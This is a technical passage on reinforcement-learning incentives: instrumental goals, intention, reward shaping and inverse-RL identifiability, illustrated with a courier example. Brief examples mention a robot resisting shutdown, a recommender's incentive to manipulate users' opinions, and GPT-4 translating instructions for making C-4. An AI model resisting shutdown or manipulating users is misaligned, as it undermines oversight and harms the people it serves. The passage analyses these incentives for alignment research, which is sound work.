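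The share account cannot identify which feature of the next state matters. Suppose that a light comes on automatically when the courier enters the switch room, and that the light earns no reward and has no effect on the corridor. The share account assigns the whole 8.1 to the next state, which includes both the light and the setting of the switch, so it cannot separate the means (setting the switch) from the by-product (the light).

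### Tracing the causes of reward

The second account traces causal effects from the decision to the reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. They analyse such goals with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph without cycles in which squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond represents a causal influence, and an arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

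The courier's diagram has a square for the choice at Start, with arrows to the switch setting, the light and the arrival time. Whether the courier halts depends on the switch setting and on a possible fault in the corridor. The reward depends on whether the courier halts and when it arrives. One path therefore runs from the choice through the switch setting and the halt to the reward. No arrow leaves the light, so no path to the reward passes through it, and the courier cannot have an instrumental goal to turn it on.

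*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example about exercise. Some physical activity makes gym clothes dirty, but dirtying them in another way does not make anyone fitter. Dirty clothes are still evidence of exercise, just as the light is evidence that the courier has visited the switch room.

If the courier could see the light before making a later choice, the diagram would have a path from the light through that choice to the reward. When every path from an event to the reward passes through the agent's actions, the agent's only instrumental goal in influencing the event is to make it more informative. The courier might then have reason to repair an unreliable bulb, but not to turn the light on regardless of what it indicates.

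A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot establish one. If no path leads from an event to the reward, the event cannot affect the reward, whatever the probabilities are. If there is a path, the reward can depend on the event, but for some probabilities it doesn't. For example, the courier's diagram is the same at p = 0 as at p = 0.5, but at p = 0 the corridor never stops anyone, so setting the switch gains nothing.

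The absence of a path is still useful to designers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) discusses a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts can change a user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate those opinions. If the reward instead depends on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, there is no longer a path from the changed opinions to the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on before their opinions changed.

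To establish that an incentive is present, one needs to know the probabilities and rewards. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X. Suppose X takes the value it would have had under some other decision, while the agent's actual decision keeps all its other effects. The incentive is present if this changes the expected reward under every optimal policy. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive, for some choice of probabilities and rewards, exactly when it has a path from the decision through X to a reward.

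At p = 0.5, the optimal courier takes the detour, and its expected return is 8.1. If the courier had made the detour but the switch had stayed off, as it does on the direct route, the expected return would be 0.5 × 8.1 = 4.05. The courier therefore has a control incentive on the switch's setting. It has no control incentive on the light, because the expected return would still be 8.1 if the courier had made the detour with the light off.

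### Guaranteeing or blocking the event

In the third account, the removal account, we change the environment so that the event can no longer be a reason for the action, then check whether the action is still optimal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define intention. As a first approximation, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good if it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he could get the money anyway. But he does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car was going to burn anyway.

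At p = 0.5, guaranteeing a safe corridor on the direct route raises that route's value from 4.5 to 9, above the 8.1 for the switch. The courier therefore intends to make the corridor safe. Guaranteeing that the light comes on leaves the direct route's value at 4.5, so the courier does not intend to turn on the light.

Ward and colleagues describe instrumental goals as goals that an agent pursues only as a means to an end. Their definition of intention covers both means and ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to deliver the coffee, and also to get the beans, operate the machine and resist being switched off before the delivery. Likewise, the courier intends both the delivery and the safe corridor. The corridor is the means, because its safety makes no difference to the reward if the delivery and its timing are held fixed.

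The first approximation fails when an agent has several reasons and no single one is enough. Suppose again that the switch room gives a reward of 2, so that at p = 0.5 the detour is worth 10.1. The direct route is worth 9 with a safe corridor, 6.5 with a reward of 2, and 11 with both, so only the two together make it at least as good as the detour. Ward and colleagues therefore allow an intended outcome to be part of a larger set, provided that guaranteeing the whole set makes the other action at least as good and guaranteeing only part of it does not. The safe corridor and the reward are then both intended outcomes, but the light is not, because the other two are enough without it.

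The final definition also takes chance into account. Suppose that the corridor has a fault in half of all cases and that the fault would stop a courier on the direct route. If there is no fault, the courier gets through on either route. Guaranteeing its passage only in the cases with a fault is enough to make the direct route worth 9, so these are the only cases in which the courier intentionally causes its own safe passage. In general, an agent that follows policy π intends a set of outcomes if there is another policy π' such that

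expected reward of π ≤ expected reward of π', with those outcomes fixed as π would have made them in certain cases,

and no smaller set of outcomes or cases satisfies the inequality. For the courier, the inequality is 8.1 ≤ 9.

Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same kind of path in the diagram as a control incentive does. But an agent can have a control incentive without the matching intention, as the courier does at p = 0.05.

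| p | Optimal action | Its value | Its value if only the setting of the switch were different | Control incentive on the setting | Courier intends to set the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | direct | 9 | 9 | no | no |
| 0.05 | direct | 8.55 | 9 | yes | no |
| 0.5 | switch | 8.1 | 4.05 | yes | yes |

At p = 0.05, the courier would gain from a safe corridor if it could have one without the delay. It can't, so it goes direct and doesn't use the switch. A control incentive means that influence over a variable would matter to the agent, while an intention explains the action the agent actually takes.

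Another test blocks the effect of an event instead of guaranteeing it. If someone disconnects the switch from the corridor at p = 0.5, the detour's value falls to 4.05 and the courier goes direct, as it does when the corridor is safe on both routes. The two tests can give different results. Suppose that the switch room gives a reward of 0.6. With a guaranteed safe corridor, the direct route wins by 9 to 8.7. With the switch disconnected, the detour wins by 4.65 to 4.5, because a delay reduces expected value by less when the delivery itself is uncertain. A removal test therefore has to specify whether the effect is guaranteed or blocked.

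### The same choice for a different reason

The share account depends on when the reward arrives, and a designer can change the timing without changing which actions are optimal. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, is one way to do this. With Φ = V*, the expected immediate reward becomes

r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s' | s, a) × V*(s') − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is the advantage of the action under an optimal policy. At p = 0.5, V* is 8.1 at Start, 5 in the corridor and 9 in the switch room. Going direct now earns 0.9 × 5 − 8.1 = −3.6 at once, and taking the switch earns 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. After that, neither route has anything more to offer. In the corridor, the courier gets 10 − 5 = 5 if it delivers the parcel and −5 if it halts, which average 0, and every step of the detour earns 0.

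The action gap is still 3.6 in favour of the switch, but all of it now comes from the first reward. On the share account, shaping has turned an entirely instrumental reason into an entirely terminal one, although the courier, the corridor and the best route have not changed.

This works in every finite discounted process. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if the highest reward available in every state is 0, the optimal actions are exactly those with reward 0. No policy can earn more than 0 in total, and always picking such an action earns exactly 0, so every optimal future value is 0 and the discount rate doesn't affect the choice. With p = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, a courier goes direct under the original delivery reward, but takes the switch if its reward is the advantage calculated at γ = 0.9. Ng, Harada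 and Russell had already singled out Φ = V* in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) because it makes the value function particularly easy to learn.

A myopic goal can make the same actions optimal. The first step of Hudson's construction sets the discount rate to 0 and makes the reward for each action its old action-value, Q*(s, a). At p = 0.5, the courier gets a reward of 4.5 for choosing the direct route and 8.1 for choosing the switch, and later rewards don't count. It still takes the switch, but now for a terminal reason. Hudson uses this step to remove an agent's instrumental reasons for protecting its goal from change. But if protecting the goal was optimal under the old reward, it is still optimal under the new one, for terminal reasons, so his construction needs further steps.

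The discount rate must be 0 here because a courier that received Q* as its reward and still used γ = 0.9 would count the same delivery several times. At p = 0, the direct route would be worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 and the detour 8.1 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 10 = 24.3, so the courier would take the detour needlessly. Using the advantage as the reward avoids this because it subtracts the value of the current state at every step.

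Marklund and colleagues give an example in which such double counting leads an agent to the worst possible average reward. At each step, the agent has a small probability of leaving a waiting state for an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1. From there it can either stay or move on to a final state, which has a large reward and returns it to the waiting state. Suppose the probability is 0.01 and the final reward is 100. Always moving on then gives an average reward of 99/102, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose a designer mistakenly assigns the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it is a useful step toward the final state. Under the mistaken rewards, moving on appears to give an average of only 105/102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying appears to give 5. The agent therefore stays forever, and its true average reward is −1 per step.

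### Evidence that separates the reasons

An observer who sees an optimal courier take the switch at p = 0.5 cannot tell whether its reason is instrumental. The four goals below all make the switch optimal, with the same action gap of 3.6. The last two columns show what happens when someone makes the direct route's corridor safe without changing the reward function.

| Goal | First reward, direct / switch | Total value, direct / switch | Total value after the change, direct / switch | Optimal action after the change |
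|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery reward, γ = 0.9 | 0 / 0 | 4.5 / 8.1 | 9 / 8.1 | direct |
| Delivery reward shaped with Φ = V*, γ = 0.9 | −3.6 / 0 | −3.6 / 0 | 0.9 / 0 | direct |
| Fixed reward equal to the old advantage, γ = 0.9 | −3.6 / 0 | −3.6 / 0 | −3.6 / 0 | switch |
| Fixed reward equal to the old Q*, γ = 0 | 4.5 / 8.1 | 4.5 / 8.1 | 4.5 / 8.1 | switch |

The second and third goals have the same expected rewards before the change, but the change affects them differently. The shaped reward still depends on whether the parcel arrives. Once the corridor is safe, the courier always gets the 5 for delivery there, so the direct route is worth −3.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.9. The fixed advantage depends only on the state and the action, so the courier still loses 3.6 for going direct after the danger has gone. If the designer recalculated the advantage or Q* for the safe corridor, the courier would go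 direct under these goals too.

Watching the courier in a changed environment can therefore distinguish the first two goals from the last two, but not from each other. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are, so the first two goals make the same actions optimal after any such change. This counts against the share account, which assigns these two goals opposite kinds of reason. The removal account treats them alike, since under both the courier takes the switch only while the direct route is dangerous.

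The difference between instrumental and terminal reasons matters for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a simple version of their method recovers the advantage of the demonstrator's policy. In several of their experiments, agents trained on that reward merely imitated the demonstrator and did badly once the environment changed. To address this, they assume that the true reward depends only on the state and infer a reward function of that form. Combining demonstrations from several tasks also reduces the ambiguity about the reward, and Skalse and colleagues give a general framework for understanding why.

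People's stated preferences do not automatically show whether they value an action for itself or for what it leads to, because those preferences may already reflect what they expect to happen later. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same state and take into account the value of the state each step leads to, a standard learning method that assumes only the rewards within the step count learns the value function plus a constant instead of the reward function. Knox and colleagues consider people who judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best possible, in which case the same kind of method learns an approximation of the advantage function. Using the exact advantage function as the reward would preserve the optimal policies in an unchanged environment. But if the learned values for the best actions are not exactly 0, the errors can add up around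 a loop.

A direct test is to guarantee the suspected means and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. For Alice, this means offering her an ice cream as healthy as the vegetables. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their definition of intention if the agent acts optimally after every such change and departs from its alternative policy only for a strictly higher reward. They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent had been trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many different places changed course to collect them.

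The agent also has to know about the change. A courier that does not know about the safe corridor will keep taking the switch, even though its reason is instrumental. The change may also affect more than the outcome in question. When Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it did, but it refused when they added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was about, in which case it had no such intention. The sentence may instead have changed how the model weighed helpfulness against harm, in which case the translation may have been intentional.

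## Which reward functions recommend the same actions

At p = 0 the courier takes the direct route because delivery earns 10, but many other reward functions would also make that route optimal. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

### Linear conditions on the reward

Suppose that an observer knows the policy π, the transition probabilities and the discount rate, and that the reward depends only on the state. All actions in a state then earn the same immediate reward, so they differ only in where they lead. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides on Ng and Russell's result, derives the condition from the Bellman equation. The policy π is optimal if and only if, for every state s and every action a,

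Σ P(s' | s, π(s)) × V^π(s') ≥ Σ P(s' | s, a) × V^π(s'), where both sums are over all next states s'.

If these inequalities hold, V^π solves the Bellman optimality equation and therefore equals V*. The values V^π look complicated, but each is a visit distribution multiplied by the rewards. Both sides are therefore weighted sums of the rewards, with weights that the observer can calculate. In matrix form, the condition for each action a is

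(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0,

where r is the vector of rewards and each matrix P has one row for each state the agent leaves.

The courier has a choice only at Start, so it has only one such inequality. Let x, y and z be the expected rewards in the corridor, the switch room and the safe corridor. Going direct is optimal at γ = 0.9 if

x ≥ y + 0.9z.

With the delivery reward and p = 0, the inequality becomes 10 ≥ 9, so it holds. It also holds for a reward function that gives 1 for being in the corridor and 0 for delivery, and for one that gives −3 in the switch room and 1 in the safe corridor. At p = 0.5, the delivery reward gives x = 5, and the inequality fails.

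If two reward functions satisfy all the inequalities, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The reward functions that satisfy the inequalities therefore form a convex cone. For the courier, this cone consists of all the points (x, y, z) on one side of a plane through the origin.

The cone always contains the reward function that is 0 everywhere, because every policy is optimal when nothing earns reward. An observer who relies on the inequalities alone therefore can't rule out that the agent has no preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, describes the usual remedy of adding a second objective. Maximum margin methods, for example, select reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. They have to limit the size of the rewards, since otherwise multiplying every reward by 10 would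 make any margin ten times as wide.

Skalse and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability. An action that it never takes must then be strictly worse, so the inequality for that action becomes strict. This rules out the all-zero reward unless the agent uses every action in every state.

The cone property holds for whole policies but not for single actions. Suppose one action leads to a fork with branches A and B, another leads to a room C, and all rewards arrive on the step after that. One reward function gives 10 on A, 0 on B and 6 in C. Another gives 0 on A, 10 on B and 6 in C. Under each, the agent should go to the fork. Under their sum, A and B are worth 10 each and C is worth 12, so the agent should go to C. The two reward functions make the same first action optimal, but they make different branches optimal at the fork.

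### What no reward function can do

When rewards depend only on the state, some policies are never the only optimal one. Suppose an agent can go to a garden or a cellar from either of two rooms. The values of the garden and the cellar don't depend on which room the agent came from, so whichever destination is better from one room is also better from the other. Going to the garden from one room and to the cellar from the other can be optimal only if the two destinations have equal value, and then every other combination of choices in the two rooms is optimal too.

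Rewards on state-action pairs remove this limit. A designer can make any deterministic policy optimal by giving a reward of 0 for the action it chooses in each state and −1 for every other action. No other policy is then optimal, except those that differ only in terminal states, where actions have no effect. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore consider it rather trivial to ask whether rewards can express a single deterministic policy (*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*).

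A designer may want to allow several policies and rule out the rest. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) call the allowed policies a set of acceptable policies in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In the strict version of the problem, a reward function must make all the acceptable policies optimal and all the others worse, measured by their value from the starting state. Abel and colleagues show that for some sets no reward function can do this.

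If the task is "take the same action in both states", no reward function makes only the acceptable policies optimal. Suppose an agent alternates between two states whatever it does, and can take action 1 or action 2 in each. It has four deterministic policies, 11, 12, 21 and 22, where the digits give its actions in the first and second states. The acceptable policies are 11 and 22. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state. Any policy that takes an optimal action in every state is optimal, so 12 and 21 are optimal too.

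The proof uses only the fact that an optimal agent can choose its action in each state separately. Skalse and Abate generalize this by showing that a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward function if and only if it contains every policy that chooses only from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state, and no others. The rule also excludes any task that requires a particular random mixture of actions, because if tossing a fair coin between two actions is optimal, always taking either one is optimal too.

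In some cases, a reward function can meet a weaker requirement that Abel and colleagues consider, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. For example, if policies 11, 12 and 21 are acceptable and only 22 is not, no reward function makes exactly those three optimal. But giving action 2 a lower reward in both states makes 22 the worst policy, which satisfies the weaker requirement.

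The relaxed rule doesn't help with "take the same action in both states". Each policy's value is the sum of the contributions from its actions in the two states. The values of 11 and 22 therefore have the same total as those of 12 and 21, so 11 and 22 can't both be higher than both of the others. A designer can still get the desired behaviour by including the agent's previous action in the state, as the courier's model includes the setting of the switch, and rewarding repetition. Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable reward function for a given task and environment, or establish that none exists.

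Skalse and Abate set a harder test, in which the reward function must put all policies in the desired order. They argue that a learning algorithm rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the policies it might find instead also matters. They consider tasks with several reward functions, such as maximising one reward once another has reached a threshold, or maximising the lower of two rewards. A single reward function can express the ordering for such a task only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards would order the policies the same way. When the task is to maximise the lower of two rewards, the best next action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received, which the state might not record.

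Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. In Skalse and Abate's example, someone prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. For a single reward, a designer can capture this preference by replacing each amount with its square root, which makes the guaranteed reward worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. This doesn't work in general over several steps, because the square roots of the individual rewards don't usually add up to the square root of their total. Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to its starting state, and prove that ordinary rewards typically can't express these either.

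### Potential shaping

A designer can change a reward function without changing which actions are optimal by multiplying all rewards by the same positive number. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, also preserves the optimal actions, and it can give a learning program earlier feedback when the original reward comes late.

To see why it is safe, consider any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … through the environment. The added rewards over the first n steps, with discounting, are

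[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The term γΦ(s₁) from the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the next one, and the same happens at every later state. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to 0, because Φ takes finitely many values and γ is below 1. The total is therefore −Φ(s₀) for every sequence of actions and states that starts at s₀.

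Shaping lowers the values of all actions in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), under every policy, so the advantages and action gaps don't change.

For the courier at p = 0, let Φ be k in the switch room and 0 everywhere else. Entering the switch room then adds 0.9k to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts k, which is discounted to 0.9k at Start. The two cancel, so the detour is still worth 8.1 and the direct route 9, however large k is.

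The bonus has to use the agent's own discount factor, γ. If the designer leaves out γ and adds Φ(s') − Φ(s), the courier gains k on entering the switch room and loses only 0.9k, after discounting, on leaving. The detour is then worth 8.1 + 0.1k, so it becomes the better route once k exceeds 9.

Ng, Harada and Russell prove in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that potential shaping is also necessary, in the sense that, without further assumptions about the process, any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies. They trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that aren't potential-based.

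A short argument for tasks with a terminal state e gives the idea. Suppose the bonus F(s, s') depends only on the two states. An agent can go from s straight to e and receive a bonus of F(s, e), or it can go through another state u and receive F(s, u) + γF(u, e). If the two totals are equal for every choice of s and u, then setting Φ(s) = −F(s, e) and Φ(e) = 0 gives

F(s, u) = F(s, e) − γF(u, e) = γΦ(u) − Φ(s),

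so F is potential shaping. If F is not potential shaping, the totals must differ for some s and u, by an amount D. One can then build an environment that contains both routes and make the route with the smaller bonus better by D/2 in real reward. Without the bonus, the agent should take that route. With the bonus, the other route is ahead by D/2.

The argument depends on choosing the environment and the real reward after seeing the bonus. *Inverse RL*, a set of course notes, makes the same qualification about the transition probabilities. In one particular environment, other bonuses may be harmless. At p = 0, for example, the courier could receive 0.5 in the switch room and keep it, and the detour would be worth 8.6, still less than 9.

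### Adding a constant to every reward

If a task never ends, adding the same number c to every reward raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

In a task that ends, the agent may collect the extra reward for longer on some routes than on others. The courier takes two steps to reach the depot by the direct route and three by the detour. If it receives c on every step until it arrives, the values at p = 0 are

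Q*(Start, direct) = 9 + (1 + 0.9)c = 9 + 1.9c

Q*(Start, switch) = 8.1 + (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)c = 8.1 + 2.71c.

The detour is better when 0.81c exceeds 0.9, which happens when c is above about 1.11. The courier then goes to the switch room only because the trip takes longer. A negative constant has the opposite effect. At p = 0.5, adding a constant below about −4.44 to the reward for each step makes the courier take the dangerous route, because that route reaches a terminal state sooner, whether or not the courier delivers the parcel.

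| Constant per step until termination | Direct, p = 0 | Switch, p = 0 | Direct, p = 0.5 | Switch, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | **−0.5** | −5.45 | **−5** | −5.45 |
| 0 | **9** | 8.1 | 4.5 | **8.1** |
| 1 | **10.9** | 10.81 | 6.4 | **10.81** |
| 2 | 12.8 | **13.52** | 8.3 | **13.52** |

Adding a constant c to every reward is a kind of potential shaping. If Φ equals −10c in every state, then at γ = 0.9 the added term is 0.9 × (−10c) + 10c = c. The proof above that shaping can't change the courier's choice assumes that the added rewards continue for ever. If they stop after n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and it can change the choice because it depends on when the courier arrives. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring Φ to be 0 in terminal states, which rules out the constant −10c. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) does not impose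 this condition, so it counts constant shifts as potential shaping. A designer therefore needs to know whether the constant continues after the task has ended.

### Changes that are safe in a known environment

If the transition probabilities are fixed, a designer can change the reward in ways other than scaling and shaping without changing which actions are optimal. For example, the designer can raise the reward for one possible next state and lower it for another, as long as the expected reward r(s, a) stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S'-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state, and prove that it is the only kind of change that leaves Q* unchanged.

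Redistribution can also assign any reward to a transition that never happens. At p = 0 the courier never halts in the corridor, so a reward of 1,000 for halting there doesn't affect its choice. If p later rises to 0.5, the expected reward in the corridor becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 505. The direct route is then worth 454.5 and the detour 8.1, so the reward for halting leads the courier to take the direct route.

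This is a serious problem for anyone who learns a reward function in one environment and uses it in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's transition probabilities differ between the two environments, redistribution can give that action any expected reward in the new one. Data that reveal only action-values, or anything calculated from them, therefore put no limits on what that expected reward could be. The result holds only if rewards can depend on the next state.

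Skalse and colleagues also describe every change that preserves the optimal actions in a fixed environment. A new reward function R' has the same optimal actions as R if and only if there is a function Ψ of states such that, for every state and action,

r'(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s' | s, a) × Ψ(s') ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R. Here r' is the expected reward under R'. They call such a change an *optimality-preserving transformation*.

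The proof uses the Bellman optimality equation for R'. Every state has at least one action that is optimal under R, and for that action the two sides are equal, so Ψ(s) is the maximum of the left-hand side over all actions. Ψ therefore solves the equation. Since the solution is unique, Ψ is the V* of R', and the actions that reach equality are the optimal actions for R'. Conversely, if R and R' have the same optimal actions, the V* of R' can serve as Ψ.

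This gives a recipe for writing down all the reward functions that share a set of optimal actions. Choose any value Ψ(s) for each state, except that terminal states keep the value 0. Then choose a shortfall δ(s, a), which is 0 for each action that should be optimal and any positive number for each of the others, and set

r'(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γ × Σ P(s' | s, a) × Ψ(s') − δ(s, a).

For the courier at p = 0, we can set Ψ to 0 everywhere and the shortfall of the switch to 5. The resulting reward function gives −5 for choosing the switch and 0 for delivery, but the courier still goes direct.

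Scaling and shaping don't allow this much freedom, because shaping leaves every shortfall unchanged and scaling multiplies them all by the same factor. A common factor can produce any shortfall when there is only one inferior action, as in the courier's case, but it can't produce every combination of shortfalls when there are several. Suppose that three actions each end the task immediately, with rewards of 10, 9 and 1. Changing the rewards to 10, 2 and 8 preserves the optimal action but reverses the order of the other two. An agent that finds only the second-best action under the new rewards gets 1 under the original rewards, instead of the 9 it would have got before the change.

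Protecting such an agent requires preserving the ranking of all policies. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that, when every state is reachable, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution.

Even positive scaling can change behavior if the agent chooses at random with probabilities that depend on the size of the gaps. Inverse reinforcement learning often uses a *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its advantage) for some positive β. At p = 0 the courier's gap is 0.9, so with β = 1 it goes direct about 71% of the time. Doubling the delivery reward raises this to about 86%. Skalse and colleagues prove that only shaping and redistribution leave these probabilities unchanged.

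| What should stay the same in a fixed environment | Changes to the reward that preserve it |
|---|---|
| All optimal action-values | redistribution |
| The choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational agent | redistribution, shaping |
| The ranking of all policies | redistribution, shaping, positive scaling |
| The optimal actions | every optimality-preserving transformation, including all of the above |

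Each row allows everything in the row above and more. The table also shows how much an observer can learn about a reward function. An observer who knows only the optimal actions can narrow it down the least. If the agent chooses randomly according to the Boltzmann model, its choices also reveal how large the gaps between the actions' values are.

### Exploration bonuses that keep optimal policies intact

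Designers often add rewards because a learning program would otherwise never find the real ones. An exploration bonus, or *intrinsic motivation*, rewards the program for reaching unfamiliar situations, but it can also draw the program away from the real rewards. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, programs with an exploration bonus called random network distillation (RND) tend to seek out risky situations, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

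Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for a way to keep the bonus without changing the optimal policies in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. Earlier potential-based methods give the program bonuses and deduct them later. One of them, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), makes the deduction on the last step of an episode, which is a single play of the game. Because of discounting, the deduction has to be larger than the bonus. If the courier received a bonus b on its first step, the deduction on its third would have to be b/0.81, or about 1.23b. Episodes of Montezuma's Revenge can last 4,500 steps, and at a discount rate of 0.99 the deduction can be about 10¹⁹ times the bonus.

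Forbes and colleagues propose a method called ADOPS, which changes a bonus only when it would affect which actions are optimal. In its ideal form, it compares two numbers. One is the total value of the action:

Q_E + F + γV_I(s'),

where Q_E is the action's optimal value from the real reward alone, F is the bonus and V_I is the most that an agent can earn in bonuses while following a policy that is optimal for the real reward. The other is the threshold V_E + V_I for the current state, where V_E is the state's optimal value from the real reward. If the action is suboptimal for the real reward but its total value reaches the threshold, ADOPS cuts the bonus until the total is a tiny amount ε below it. If the action is optimal for the real reward but its total falls short, ADOPS raises the bonus to make up the difference.

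Suppose the courier at p = 0 gets a bonus of 0.5 for choosing the switch. The detour is then worth 8.6, which is below the threshold of 9, so ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged. A bonus of 2 would raise the total to 10.1, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to 0.9 − ε, which brings the total to 9 − ε. Potential shaping would take back the whole bonus in both cases. ADOPS can therefore reduce the switch's shortfall from 0.9 to almost nothing, while potential shaping keeps it at 0.9.

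Forbes and colleagues prove that potential-based methods can't produce every bonus that preserves the optimal policies. Their example is a bonus equal to the real reward. Adding it doubles every reward, so the optimal policies stay the same. In any environment where actions matter, the total of this bonus depends on what the agent does next, so potential-based methods can't produce it because their total bonus can't depend on the agent's next actions.

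The optimal values in a game like Montezuma's Revenge are unknown, so the practical version of ADOPS uses learned estimates of the current policy's values. The proof for this version assumes at first that the estimates are exact. It also assumes that training ends only in policies that Forbes and colleagues call stable. A policy is unstable if changing its action in one state looks at least as good before the change, and changing it back looks strictly worse afterwards. They argue that any competent learning algorithm would move away from such a policy. They extend the result to inexact estimates by assuming that the estimates converge.

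They then compared several methods on Montezuma's Revenge, all of which used the RND bonus.

| Method | What it does with the bonus | Runs | Game reward compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBIM, two versions | takes it all back at the end of the episode | 1 each | none at all |
| Generalized reward matching (GRM), two versions | takes it back one step later | 10 each | lower (p-values 0.009 and 0.031) |
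| Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) | reduces it to zero by the middle of training | 20 | lower (p-value 0.059) |
| ADOPS | adjusts it when it would change the optimal actions | 20 | higher |
| ADOPES | as ADOPS, but phases in the adjustments during training | 20 | higher (p-value 0.038) |

The PBIM programs quickly learned to stand still, which Forbes and colleagues attributed to the very large deductions that cancel earlier bonuses. PIES did well early on, but its performance fell as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. ADOPS and ADOPES both clearly outperformed PIES (p < 0.0001). ADOPES starts with the unadjusted bonus because the value estimates are poor early in training. A version of ADOPES with half the usual bonus learned faster than the other methods, which suggests that the standard bonus was too large and may explain why PIES started well.

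The evidence that the new methods beat the plain bonus is weaker. It comes from one game, and Forbes and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement over RND only for ADOPES. A p-value of 0.038 is not strong evidence when three variants are compared. The game scores also don't show whether the optimal policies stayed the same, so the claim that they did rests on the proof and its assumptions.

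Even if the proof applies, it shows only that the optimal policies are preserved. Forbes and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷ in their experiments. With a bonus of 2 for the switch, the courier's two routes would differ by only 10⁻⁷ in adjusted value. A learning program that stopped just short of the optimum could easily end up on the detour, whose real value is 0.9 lower.

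## Reward changes that alter the optimal action

Shaping and positive scaling preserve the optimal actions, however large they are. Most other changes to a reward function do not guarantee this. If a designer estimates rewards from noisy data or adds a seemingly harmless bonus, whether the best action stays optimal depends on the size of the change and the action gap.

### How far the rewards can move

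Suppose that two reward functions differ by at most ε on every step, and let D be the largest difference between their optimal action-values over all states and actions. For any action, the immediate rewards differ by at most ε. The value of the next state is the value of its best action, so it differs by at most D, which discounting reduces to γD. Therefore D ≤ ε + γD, which rearranges to

D ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

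Xu (2025) gives this proof in *The Policy Cliff* and notes that the result is standard. In the worst case, the best action's value falls by ε/(1 − γ) and another action's value rises by the same amount. The best action therefore stays best if its original value exceeds every other action's by more than 2ε/(1 − γ).

For the courier at p = 0, the gap is 0.9 and 2ε/(1 − γ) is 20ε, so going direct stays optimal for any ε below 0.045. But if a designer adds a bonus only for choosing the switch, the bonus has to be more than 0.9, twenty times that bound, to make the switch optimal.

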